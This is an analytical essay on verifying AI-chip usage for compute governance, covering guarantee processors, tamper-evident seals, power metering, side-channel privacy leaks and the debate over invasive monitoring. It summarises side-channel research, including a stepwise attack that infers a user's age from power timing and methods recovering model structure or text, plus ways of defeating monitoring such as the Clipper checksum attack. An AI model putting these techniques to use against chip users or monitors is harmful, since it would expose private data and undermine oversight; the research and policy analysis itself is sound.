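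The probes look most useful for testing a claim that chips are idle. If a company says that 2,000 GPUs are waiting for a power connection upgrade, quick replies from all of them would be decent evidence that they are idle. A slow reply adds little information when the owner already admits that the chips are busy.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are proposed hardware that would make a chip's reports reliable even if its owner is a state. Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues describe the design in reports commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It adds to an AI chip a guarantee processor, which monitors the chip's work and checks claims about it, and a secure enclosure, which protects the chip and the processor from physical interference.

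The guarantee processor would be small and separate, with an open-source design, so that people who don't trust Nvidia or each other could examine it. It might use data from the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power draw. It would check locally whether the job met a particular guarantee and, if it did, sign a certificate saying so. The owner could then show the certificate to a regulator without handing over the measurements.

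In the most ambitious version, called the interlock design, everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through a component that the guarantee processor can read. Verifiers can then treat the chip as a black box and don't have to trust its own counters. The design also makes large jobs easier to interpret, because the traffic between chips shows how their work fits together, which is hard to tell from individual chips that are all multiplying matrices.

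Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing capacity, and encrypting its PCIe traffic would take 0.5%. Encrypting everything that moves to and from the chip's main memory would take about 11%. Purpose-built circuits could do the work instead. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think developers might tolerate an overhead of 1–2% in normal circumstances and 5% if regulations required it.

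The time required is a more serious obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the components into new AI chips would take one to four years of design work, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If Nvidia had started in April 2025, when they published, the protected chips would have displaced the older ones between the start of 2029 and early 2033.

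Adding the hardware to existing servers would be quicker. A guarantee processor could go into a spare expansion slot, or a modified network card could do its job. Network cards are good candidates because they already handle the traffic between servers, and data-centre companies can swap one maker's card for another's. But an added part is easier to separate from the chip it monitors, and someone has to ensure that it is installed in every server.

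Firmware updates would be faster still. Nvidia's GPUs already contain small general-purpose processors, some with access to everything on the chip, and Nvidia could program them to make reports. But outsiders would find it harder to verify what such firmware does on a proprietary chip, which matters because fears of back doors dominate much of the debate about on-chip monitoring.

### Seals and inspections

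Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show signs of tampering, from tamper-responsive ones, which use sensors to detect a breach and then erase the chip's secret keys or disable the chip. A tamper-responsive enclosure is necessary if the hardware has to enforce limits on future use. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify reports about past use, because inspectors can find the damage later. It is also simpler and probably needs no battery.

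One design combines features of both. A fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's wall has electrical properties that vary slightly from one unit to the next, and the device derives its signing key from them. Cutting through the wall changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the right key or sign its reports validly.

Seals work only if people inspect them. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips in separate enclosures and has opened 500 of them. If inspectors examine 60 at random and recognise every broken seal, the chance that they find at least one is

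*1 − (1 − 500/10,000)^60 ≈ 95%*

If they recognise only half of the broken seals, the chance falls to about 78%. Both figures are high for a check that covers fewer than 1% of the chips.

An operator who opened only 20 enclosures would have an 89% chance of escaping notice. But 20 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak would need about 40 years to reach the EU's threshold. Random inspection therefore suits rules about very large training runs, since tampering with only a few chips is the hardest to find but also the least useful. It offers much less protection against theft of a model's weights, for which one compromised device could be enough.

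Petrie and Aarne point to techniques that inspectors already use for nuclear material, such as seals and round-the-clock cameras, and note that data centres usually have the cameras. They also expect whistleblowers to limit how far a company would go. Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped alter cars to cheat emissions tests, and the scheme still came out. A state could involve hundreds of specialists and keep them quiet more easily. Petrie and Aarne doubt that even the best current enclosures would withstand an attack by a state, although they can't estimate what the attack would cost per chip.

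Maintenance complicates the use of sealed enclosures. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the job was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults accounted for 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians need to replace parts quickly, and every repair inside an enclosure breaks a seal for a legitimate reason. Operators could install spare chips and leave the broken ones in place, or enclose a whole rack instead of each chip. A larger enclosure is easier to build around existing equipment, but a single breach exposes many more chips. The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single B200.

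### Instruments that belong to the verifier

A verifier can avoid much of this by using its own instruments. Researchers have detected training with electrical current probes and building meters, which don't depend on the driver, the firmware or a signature from the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings difficult to falsify without physical changes to the equipment.

Inspectors can also check a chip's report against external readings. Suppose 10,000 chips report an average draw of 400 watts each, or 4 megawatts in total, while a meter on their supply records 9 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment might explain some of the difference, but an inspector would want an explanation for the rest. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison on a small scale, validating a desktop GPU's reported power against a smart plug during 49 workloads. They argue that monitoring at several levels,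 from the chip to the building, makes evasion harder because the evader has to deceive all of them at once.

The drawback is that someone needs physical access to the building. When the chips are rented by a cloud tenant, the provider already has that access because it owns the building and its meters. An operator that owns its data centre has to admit the verifier's staff, let them attach equipment to its power cables and accept return visits. Metering the building's supply takes far less equipment than putting a probe on every chip, but the meters have to cover every supply line and can't show which chips did the work.

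The equipment stays on site between inspections, under the operator's control like the chips it measures, so it needs its own tamper-evident seal and signing key. But a current probe is much easier to seal than a GPU that gives off a kilowatt of heat.

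## What usage data reveals, and how coarse reports limit it

A current probe that belongs to the verifier makes readings harder to fake, but both the probe and the chip's own counters may record information the verifier should not have. Rahman and Tajdari call the nine basic readings content-agnostic because they capture physical effects, such as power draw and temperature, and give no access to a model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the number of layers). On this view, a monitor that uses only these readings preserves the customer's privacy.

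The claim is true of what the monitor reads, but privacy also depends on what someone can infer from those readings. Researchers have inferred hyperparameters from power and temperature alone. How much that matters depends on whose information is exposed and whether a report would include the readings that revealed it.

### Whose secrets are at stake

People who use an AI service have an interest in personal privacy because their prompts may concern their health, work or relationships. So does a student or freelance programmer who rents a single chip, because a record of when the chip was busy partly shows when that person was working.

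Companies worry more about trade secrets. A rival would like to know how large a developer's next model is, when its training will finish and how much spare computing power the developer has. The company collecting the data may itself be a rival. Google and Microsoft, for instance, rent out chips and also build their own models.

A government may consider the existence of a cluster secret, as well as a sudden rise in its use. Averaging the usage data does little to satisfy a defence ministry that objects to any report at all. A treaty could instead exempt a limited number of chips, too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

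### Network structure from cables and radio waves

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. A neural network runs as a sequence of steps, and different kinds of step draw different amounts of current. The magnetic signal drops sharply between steps because the chip briefly idles.

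A first program labelled the type of step at each moment in a single recording, and other programs estimated the size of each layer. A final calculation adjusted the estimates so that each layer's output matched the next layer's input, as it must. The reconstructed sequence of steps was exactly right for 40 of 64 test networks.

The sensor took 47,000 samples a second, and the team judged that a slower one would struggle to capture the shortest steps. The signal depended on the input's size but not its values. Someone who recorded an image classifier this way could learn how its developer had built it, but not what was in the pictures.

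By February 2026, attackers no longer needed to reach the cable. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues picked up radio emissions from five models of consumer GPU with equipment that fits in a backpack. Their system labelled 97.6% of the signal with the correct layer type and got 94.0% of the hyperparameters right on 260 network designs that were new to it. It worked through a concrete wall and at distances of up to six metres, but at seven metres the accuracy of the layer labels fell to 42.3%.

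Neither team reconstructed a large language model running on data-centre chips. Xiao and colleagues recorded signals from such models but left reconstruction for future work, and they expect a model spread over several GPUs to require several antennas. A hall with thousands of chips running at once would be a much harder target than one desktop computer.

Ordinary telemetry doesn't contain these signals. Xiao and colleagues reduced their signals to 10,000 samples a second, still 10,000 times the rate of a monitor that reads the chip's counters once a second. But a verifier's own probe that is good at detecting training may also capture a lot about the model's design. Gargiulo and Kulp could still classify workloads at about 39,000 samples a second, close to the rate Maia and colleagues used to reconstruct networks. A developer could reasonably insist that the verifier analyse the probe's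 recordings on site and then delete them.

### Model identity from ordinary readings

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used only power and temperature, two of the nine basic readings. It considers an attacker who rents part of a GPU through Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature. MIG gives each customer separate memory and arithmetic units, but the power and temperature sensors cover the whole chip, and customers can query them without administrator rights.

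The team ran eight public language models on an A40, a data-centre GPU, and took seven readings a second for two minutes at a time. With 100 recordings of each model, they trained a classifier to identify which of four families a model belonged to. It was right 89% of the time on average. Within two of the families, further classifiers always identified the right number of layers or attention heads, which are parallel components that relate the words in a text to each other. Running other jobs on the same chip reduced accuracy only slightly.

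This is direct evidence against the strong version of the privacy claim, because layers and attention heads are hyperparameters. But the classifiers chose from a fixed set of options, which wouldn't include a rival's unreleased model. Half the recordings came from a single family, so always guessing that family would have scored 50%. The perfect scores were for choosing among four known models in one family and between two in the other. The largest of the eight models had about 3 billion parameters, and each recording began with the chip cooled to 28 °C.

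A coarse report might keep some of this information. The models differed visibly in how much power they drew and how quickly they warmed the chip, so even a two-minute average could help distinguish them. But a monthly average for a commercial service would mix busy hours with quiet ones, and probably several models too, so it would mainly reflect demand.

Data traffic can also identify models. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Veiled Pathways, that used PCIe traffic, also among the nine readings, to identify which language model another customer was running. *NVBleed* (2025) similarly used activity on the NVLink connections between GPUs to identify scientific programs and deep-learning models. This privacy risk complicates a verifier's work because NVLink traffic is some of the best evidence of whether chips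 are training a model together.

When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, Nvidia replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG. If operators disabled it for everyone, the verifier would lose its data too. The researchers suggested restricting the sensors to administrators and showing ordinary users only key figures such as utilization and memory use. This would protect customers from each other and still let the provider check customers' declarations.

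### Text and personal details

The most alarming result concerns mixture-of-experts models, which select components called experts to process each token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to recover a text using only a list of the experts that processed each token.

Researchers ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers, each of which routes a token to four of 32 experts. They then trained a second model to reconstruct the text from the expert selections. On 32-token passages that were not in its training data, this decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens. A simpler decoder that processed each token separately recovered 63.1%.

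Such accuracy is possible because there are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, and the model makes a choice in every layer. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated that the selections for one token contain up to 206 bits of information, while identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits. Much of the information is repeated across layers, but the margin is large enough to allow for that.

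The experiment began with a complete and accurate list of selections, which an attacker would first have to obtain. *MoEcho* (2025) showed one way to get part of that list on an Nvidia A6000. Its attack estimated how much work each expert did from detailed performance counters, and recovered most of the order in which the experts ran from activity in a cache of memory addresses. None of the nine basic readings identifies an expert, and neither does a monthly summary of them.

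A rough calculation rules out recovering whole texts from basic telemetry. Suppose each of the nine readings takes up 20 bits, enough for any whole number up to about a million. One set of readings then holds 180 bits, which could encode about ten tokens if used for nothing else. In the training job at Samsung SDS, each chip processed roughly 2,000 tokens a second. Fitting one second of that text into one set of readings would require compressing it two hundredfold, but text can be compressed only several times over. A monthly report of nine figures could hold at most about ten uncompressed tokens, even if it were designed to carry text.

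That argument doesn't apply to single facts, because an age group or a yes-or-no answer takes only a few bits. Fu and colleagues showed in November 2026 that power readings can contain such a fact. They studied models that compress a conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, called a recurrent state, and reuse it for later requests. The state affects which experts the model uses, even when every user sends the same new request.

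Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker asks the service to continue a user's session in a batch with 15 copies of a known session, using the same fixed words for all of them.
2. If the user's session calls for experts that the known session doesn't use, the chip has to run additional groups of calculations, so the batch takes longer.
3. The attacker reads the chip's power every 20 milliseconds to find out when the work ends, and compares this with a batch made up only of known sessions.
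4. After repeating the procedure with four different known sessions, the attacker has four measurements. A statistical model fitted to other people's data turns them into an estimate of the user's age.

Fu and colleagues tested this on 60 invented authors from a research data set. Their age estimates were off by an average of 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 for always guessing the median age. That is a weak result for more than five minutes of measurement per person, and the attacker also needed permission to submit requests to the user's session. Still, the chip's power draw revealed some information about the person using it, and the researchers recommend that cloud operators treat whole-chip power readings as customer data.

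| Study | What the researchers recovered | Signal they used | In a monthly summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Network structure | Magnetic field of the power cable, 47,000 samples a second | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Network structure | Radio emissions, reduced to 10,000 samples a second | No |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Model family and size, from a known set | Power and temperature, 7 readings a second | Only the averages |
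| Nuriyev and Kulp | Text | The experts chosen for every token | No |
| Fu and colleagues | A rough estimate of a user's age | Power, 50 readings a second, during repeated requests | Only the average |

### What a summary still gives away

A coarse report removes most of these risks to users, but trade secrets are harder to protect because some of them are coarse figures. The total compute of a training run is the clearest example. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four. The total is therefore

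*training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

If a rival learned that a training run took 1.04 × 10^25 operations, it could narrow down the model's size but not determine it exactly. Assuming that the developer used 20 tokens of data per parameter, the rival would estimate about 294 billion active parameters. Assuming 100 tokens per parameter, it would estimate about 132 billion. The rival would also learn how much computing the developer was willing to devote to the run.

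Average memory use gives an upper limit on a model's size. If one copy of a model runs on eight chips, each with 60 GB in use, the model can have at most 240 billion 16-bit weights. It probably has fewer, because some of the memory holds users' conversations.

Utilization reports show spare capacity directly. If GPU utilization averages 60%, the chips were idle 40% of the time, which a cloud salesperson would find useful in a negotiation. If utilization stays at 95% for four months and then drops to 50%, a rival might guess that a training run has ended and a new model is coming.

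A regulator can reduce these leaks without losing much. It may need a compute figure within weeks, but it can wait a year before publishing anything based on that figure. It can also ask for a range instead of an exact total. A report that a run took between 10^24 and 10^25 operations is enough to show it was below the EU's threshold, and it makes the rival's estimate of the model's size much vaguer. A yes-or-no answer computed inside the chip would reveal even less.

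### The comparison with household electricity meters

Electricity meters have raised a similar problem for homes. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, explains that a traditional meter gives the utility one total a month, while a smart meter sends readings often enough to reveal much about what the occupants are doing. Each appliance has a recognisable load curve, which is its pattern of power use over time. An electric car charges at a steady rate for hours, while a refrigerator switches on and off all night. Someone with a collection of these curves can look for them in a household's readings.

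Residents of Naperville, Illinois, sued their city over its electricity utility's data collection. According to Hawkins (2018), the utility collected readings every 15 minutes and stored them for up to three years. The residents' group argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that collecting the smart-meter data was a search, since the readings could reveal when people were home and which appliances they used. But it found the search reasonable because the government had significant interests in the programme and the residents' privacy interests were diminished. The court limited its decision to the circumstances of the case and warned that shorter intervals between readings could change the outcome.

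Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, pointed out that under the court's reasoning, collecting the readings counts as a search at least until such meters come into general public use. Legal protection against a monitoring technology could therefore weaken as the technology spreads.

Chip telemetry is much more detailed than Naperville's 15-minute meter readings. One reading a second is 900 times as frequent. An hourly average is four times as coarse as the city's data, and a monthly average is as coarse as a reading from an old-fashioned meter.

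The comparison is imperfect because a home has a few occupants, while a chip that runs a popular chatbot may combine requests from thousands of strangers. American law also protects homes more strongly than business premises. The biggest difference is that coarse reporting protects a household much better than a company. Most households would not mind if a stranger learned how much electricity they used in June, but an AI developer might consider its compute use that month one of its most valuable secrets.

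An individual who rents one chip is the customer most like a household. A regulator can avoid collecting that person's data by requiring reports only from large installations. The regulator would lose very little information that matters, because nobody can train a frontier model on one chip.

### What coarseness costs the verifier

A monthly average is enough for compute accounting, but the classifiers in the 2026 studies look for patterns that last seconds or less.

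Rahman and Tajdari divided their readings into windows, testing lengths from five seconds to two minutes. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds or more. These results don't show that the classifier would work equally well on two-minute averages, because every window still contained a reading for each second. A two-minute window gave the classifier 1,080 numbers, while a two-minute average would give it nine.

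Of the classifier's 166 features, 117 are ordinary statistics, 13 for each of the nine readings. If a report gave only one average per reading, nine of the 117 would remain, along with a few ratios between readings. The forest that separates training from inference would have essentially no features left, because it does not use absolute levels of power and memory.

Rahman and Tajdari did not test readings taken less often than about once a second, and they list the lowest workable rate as future work. Their results therefore include no accuracy figure for readings taken once a minute, hour or day. Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment doesn't provide one either, since even their most reduced recordings had tens of thousands of samples a second.

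Instead of averaging, a monitor could shorten the record by reporting how much of the month each chip spent in each of ten power bands. This would distinguish a chip that alternates between full power and idling from one that draws moderate power constantly, even if their averages were the same. It would still hide the order of events, including the regular power dips from weight updates, and a rival who saw the report could learn how long the chips were idle. Ten numbers might be a good compromise, but someone would have to test whether a classifier could do anything useful with them.

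### Adding noise with differential privacy

Statistical agencies face a similar difficulty when they publish figures about people. One of their tools is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result so that it reveals very little about any one participant. A method *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one participant's data, and for any set *S* of possible results,

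*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]*

Here Pr stands for probability, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, one participant's data can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

To protect an average, a statistician can add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of this noise is also its average size:

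*noise scale = largest change one participant can cause ÷ ε*

Suppose a cloud provider wants to publish the mean utilization of 200 customers. Each customer's figure lies between 0% and 100%, so one customer can shift the mean by at most 100/200 = 0.5 percentage points. With ε = 1, the noise scale is 0.5 points, and the published mean will be within 1.5 points of the true mean 95% of the time. That error is small enough for studying national trends in computing.

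For a report on a single customer, the largest possible change and the noise scale are both 100 points. If the customer's true utilization is 40%, there is a 61% chance that the noisy figure will be below 0% or above 100%. The provider could reduce the noise scale to 5 points by setting ε to 20, but then one participant's data could make a result up to 485 million times as likely, leaving almost no privacy protection.

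A better choice of noise would not solve this problem, because a report on one installation is useful only if it depends on that installation, and differential privacy makes a result almost independent of any one participant.

Noise added to a report on one installation can hide smaller details, such as the activity on a particular day. If the report averages 30 daily figures, one day can shift the result by at most 3.3 percentage points. Noise on that scale would conceal any single day's activity but leave the month's overall level visible. This might satisfy a developer who wants to hide the date of a large test, but not one who wants to hide its total compute.

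Even published averages are harder to protect when a few customers dominate. Suppose the provider averages over its 50,000 chips instead of its customers, and one developer rents 10,000 of them. That developer can shift the average by up to 20 percentage points, so the noise scale at ε = 1 is also 20 points. This is likely in frontier AI, where a few companies use a large share of the chips.

Publishing the figure repeatedly also weakens the protection. Twelve monthly averages, each at ε = 1, can add up to ε = 12 over the year. To keep the year's total at 1, the provider in the example with 200 customers would have to raise each month's noise scale from 0.5 to 6 points, so it might do better to publish once a year.

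### Who gets to see the details

Noise can't protect a report on one installation, so rules about access have to. Heim and colleagues separate record keeping from reporting. The provider keeps selected, high-level information about how customers use its chips, and gives information to the authorities when the law requires it. They expect these records to help researchers study policy and investigators trace who was responsible after an incident.

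Tiered access extends this principle. The more a set of data reveals, the harder it is to obtain:

| Data | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Averages over many customers, with noise added | Anyone |
| One customer's monthly compute, as a total or a range | The regulator, on request |
| Second-by-second readings | Nobody outside the provider, unless a law or court order requires their release |

Code, prompts and weights stay outside the scheme altogether.

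The provider would have to store the detailed readings securely, but storage is not a serious obstacle. Nine readings a second from each of 10,000 chips, at four bytes per reading, take up about 0.93 terabytes a month. Each day, the provider could encrypt the file and send the regulator a hash of it. The regulator would learn practically nothing from the hash. If a court later ordered the provider to open the file, the regulator could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. The hash wouldn't show whether the readings were false when the provider first recorded them.

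Storing detailed readings also creates a risk that hackers will steal them or that a rival will try to obtain them through a lawsuit. Keeping them for less time reduces that risk, but a leading training run can take months, so a provider that deleted everything after 30 days could destroy the evidence before the regulator had any reason to ask for it. Naperville's limit of three years seems long for data this detailed. A year might be enough, with an exception for files in an open investigation.

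Tiered reporting does not remove the trade-off between privacy and classification. A regulator that receives only monthly totals can't recognise disguised training, so it depends on the provider to run a classifier on the detailed readings and report anything suspicious. This can work when the provider and the customer are separate companies. A developer that owns its chips would be keeping the sealed record of its own conduct, so a protected monitor on the hardware would have to make the record instead, and an outside body would have to hold a copy of the key that unseals it.

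## The case against invasive monitoring

A regulator that can't detect disguised training from monthly totals might ask for the code, the training data, the prompts or the weights. With those, it could check almost any claim about a workload. Many writers on compute governance reject such access. Their reasons differ a lot in strength, and a new law or a better tool would remove some of them.

### What counts as invasive

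Monitoring is invasive if it exposes code, data, prompts or model weights, or if it follows activity closely without the user's agreement.

| Example | What the monitor gets |
|---|---|
| A cloud provider's staff read a customer's training code | The developer's methods |
| A company that hosts a chatbot gives a regulator its log of prompts | Private conversations |
| Firmware copies a model's weights and sends them to an inspector | A working copy of the model |
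| A chip maker keeps a permanent remote connection to chips it has sold | A continuous view of activity, and perhaps a way to interfere |

A permanent remote connection can be invasive even if it carries only power readings, because the owner may be unable to inspect or stop what it sends. Whether the customer has agreed to the access also matters a great deal. An engineer who reads a customer's code at the customer's request, to fix a fault, is providing ordinary support. But a customer can agree only for itself. If a chatbot company opens its logs to a regulator, the people whose conversations are in them may not know.

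Critics argue separately that invasive monitoring is unrealistic, because it wouldn't work or nobody would adopt it, and that it is unacceptable, because it would be wrong even if it worked. A cheaper tool or a new law can make an unrealistic scheme feasible, but it wouldn't answer the objection that a government should not read private conversations.

The usual argument has five premises:

1. Cloud contracts bar providers from looking at customers' content.
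2. A channel for monitoring a chip is also a way to attack it.
3. Buyers would switch to suppliers that don't monitor them.
4. Detailed monitoring slows the chips too much.
5. Broad visibility into computing threatens civil liberties and concentrates power.

The objections about contracts, buyers and speed mostly concern whether invasive monitoring is realistic, while the civil liberties objection concerns whether it is acceptable. The security objection bears on both questions, because a weakness in the chip could make the scheme fail and also harm innocent people.

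### Contracts, and the laws that override them

Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to give cloud providers direct access to customers' code and data, mainly for contractual reasons. Providers promise not to access customer data without permission, except to maintain the cluster or when the law compels them. They typically audit employees' access to customer data, recording who opened it, when, and whether they were authorized. They also design their systems so that staff can't normally inspect or keep a customer's code, data or hyperparameters.

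A legislature can change these current practices. Heim and colleagues list laws that already require compute providers to deal with content, including a duty to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Anti-terrorism laws may also require them to monitor and restrict harmful material. A statute could extend such duties to the code of very large training runs.

Companies that host models also routinely handle their customers' prompts, and some already screen for misuse. Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Position* (Goemans, Altman et al., 2026) describes how a cloud provider that hosts models could limit such screening. Software would keep and inspect particular logs only when a highly precise filter indicated a specific misuse, such as work on a pathogen.

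They are more doubtful about monitoring customers who rent chips and run their own models. Monitoring the content of these customers' workloads might need advances in confidential computing, and even then they question whether it would be legally and commercially viable at the required scale. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing, so they are well placed to judge what customers would tolerate, but their employer has a stake in the answer.

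Contracts therefore bar providers from monitoring customers on their own initiative, but not from complying with a lawful order. An order about one suspect is still far narrower than a duty to read the code of every large customer. With confidential computing, a court may also have to compel the customer instead of the provider, because a provider that can't read the customer's data can't disclose what it contains.

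### A channel that someone else could use

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the agency demanded an explanation of the chip's risk of back doors, which are hidden ways into a system that bypass its normal protections. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the agency said that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips.

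The Chinese agency also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips as grounds for its suspicion. That May, two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling or exploitation.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or let anyone access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But the US government had let H20 sales resume only about two weeks before the summons, and Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more, so suspicion alone could lose the company many sales.

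Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes the security argument that a built-in control for disabling a chip remotely is a single point of failure, because a hacker who takes it over could disable the chip too. Nvidia's GPUs also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so the damage could go far beyond AI. The company doesn't object to monitoring software that customers choose to use, only to permanent hardware controls that the user can't remove.

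Nvidia had sales to protect, but its argument is sound for any control that can change what a chip does. It is weaker against reporting that only sends data out of the chip. Someone who stole monthly utilization figures would learn trade secrets but could not use them to turn off any chips. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes a tool that customers install themselves and that can't disable a GPU.

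#### Verification that the user starts

In 2024, CNAS answered the charge of secret surveillance by proposing that a chip's user make claims, which another party then verifies. The user starts the exchange and knows what it contains, so nobody has to monitor the chip in secret.

This addresses the fear of spying better than the fear of remote control, because CNAS also recommended operating licences. A security module would stop the chip from working unless it held a current licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A user who refused a legally required check could lose the licence. Nvidia and the Chinese government would presumably both call that a kill switch.

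A government can adopt the verification without the licences, but it then needs another penalty for customers who refuse to take part, such as a fine or a ban on further purchases. Those penalties work on a company within the government's jurisdiction, but not on one that already has its chips and has moved them abroad.

China has objected to milder measures as well. When Nvidia developed an optional tool for estimating a chip's location, the same Chinese regulator asked whether such features could be back doors. According to TRT World, security specialists say that developers can build location checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. They may well be right, but a buyer who distrusts Nvidia cannot confirm this by examining its firmware, which is closed to outsiders.

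#### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's essay compares proposals for built-in controls with the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls in a way that the police could still decode. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. An investigator with legal authority to tap a call could get both halves.

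For this to work, the chip sent an extra block of data with every call, which identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the call's key. The receiving chip refused to decode the call unless the block's 16-bit checksum, a short number used to detect errors, was correct.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in this arrangement. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a random block passes the test about once in 65,536 attempts. A computer could generate random blocks until one passed. The caller could then use Clipper's strong encryption without the police learning anything from the block.

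Nvidia mentions flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system. In Blaze's attack on Clipper, however, the person tampering was the one under surveillance. Clipper is therefore good evidence that users can defeat a monitoring channel, but weaker evidence that outsiders will break in through one. Few people bought devices with the chip, so nobody learned how well the two agencies would have protected millions of keys.

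Civil-liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed Clipper from the start, and the government had given up on it by 1996. Businesses had other ways to encrypt their calls, and foreign customers had no reason to want a phone that American agencies could decode.

The Clipper chip gave the government access to content, which a monthly report of power use does not, so the comparison doesn't extend to every kind of chip reporting. It fits firmware that copies weights or a service that logs prompts for the state much better.

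### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

Customers can avoid monitoring more easily when a single cloud provider imposes it than when a law does. A company that dislikes its provider's rules can rent from another, often within weeks. Sastry and colleagues suggest that customers may come to prefer the providers least able to monitor them. A law that covers every provider in a country removes that choice at home, but customers can still rent abroad. Heim and colleagues therefore think their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. They also warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign public bodies.

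Avoiding a chip maker's monitoring is much harder. CNAS notes that a few allied countries cover the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. Some steps in making AI chips have only one manufacturer, while Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use nuclear goods under international control has between 6 and 59. Nvidia is already using its position. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in the region reportedly have to join its monitoring programme to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips.

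Suppliers may lose this power if they use it too freely. Sastry and colleagues argue that cutting off China's access to chips gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. Building one would be extremely difficult, but if China succeeded, the United States would have fewer chips to monitor and less influence over them.

CNAS also worries about driving customers away from American technology, but it blames far-reaching export controls and presents on-chip verification as a milder alternative. Many Chinese companies that can't otherwise buy advanced American chips would probably accept monitored ones, but their government might still forbid it. When President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200 to China, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

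#### The Pentium III serial number

Even a dominant chip supplier can lose a dispute over privacy. In January 1999, Intel announced that each Pentium III processor would have a unique serial number that software could read. The company expected the number to help online shops recognise customers and businesses track their computers. Privacy groups feared that websites would use it to follow people across the internet and called for a boycott.

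Intel made most of the world's PC processors when it announced the Pentium III's processor serial number. But within days it said the number would be off by default, and it left the feature out of the Pentium 4, launched in 2000.

The serial number identified the machine without revealing its content or usage. That is the least revealing of the four levels of visibility, yet the public still rejected it. Ordinary buyers saw little benefit in the number, and it identified computers they used in their private lives. Businesses that rent AI chips today, by contrast, depend on something similar, a unique signing key in every GPU, because it proves to them that the hardware is genuine. Acceptance seems to depend heavily on whether the feature benefits the people using the hardware.

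Supplier concentration could therefore help a government introduce limited reporting from data-centre chips, particularly if the same system helps customers manage their machines. It would do little to help a government introduce monitoring that copies model weights. A developer would gain nothing from the copying and could lose its main asset, so it would have a strong reason to pay for an alternative.

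### What detailed profiling costs

Some monitoring would slow the chips so much that nobody would leave it on. Critics can cite a figure from *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for checking claims about a model's size using hardware counters. The method can check, for example, whether a cloud service is running a model as large as the one its customers pay for.

Rahman and Tajdari report that collecting the counters adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time. The job would therefore take 13 to 54 times as long, and a chatbot's two-second answer would take between 26 seconds and nearly two minutes. The slowdown comes from Nsight Compute, a tool Nvidia built for debugging kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs as the steps of a job. *Wave* uses it to read 24 counters for each kernel.

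The team's public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, confirms that the team measured the slowdown for inference on three GPU models, including the H100. It also shows that the check on minimum model size needs very little data. The model generates only two tokens, and the verifier uses the counters to work out whether a smaller model than the provider claimed could have produced them.

A verifier doesn't need to profile every request. If it profiled one in 1,000, chosen at random, the average added time would be between 1.2% and 5.3%. That is roughly within the overhead that Petrie and Aarne thought developers might tolerate.

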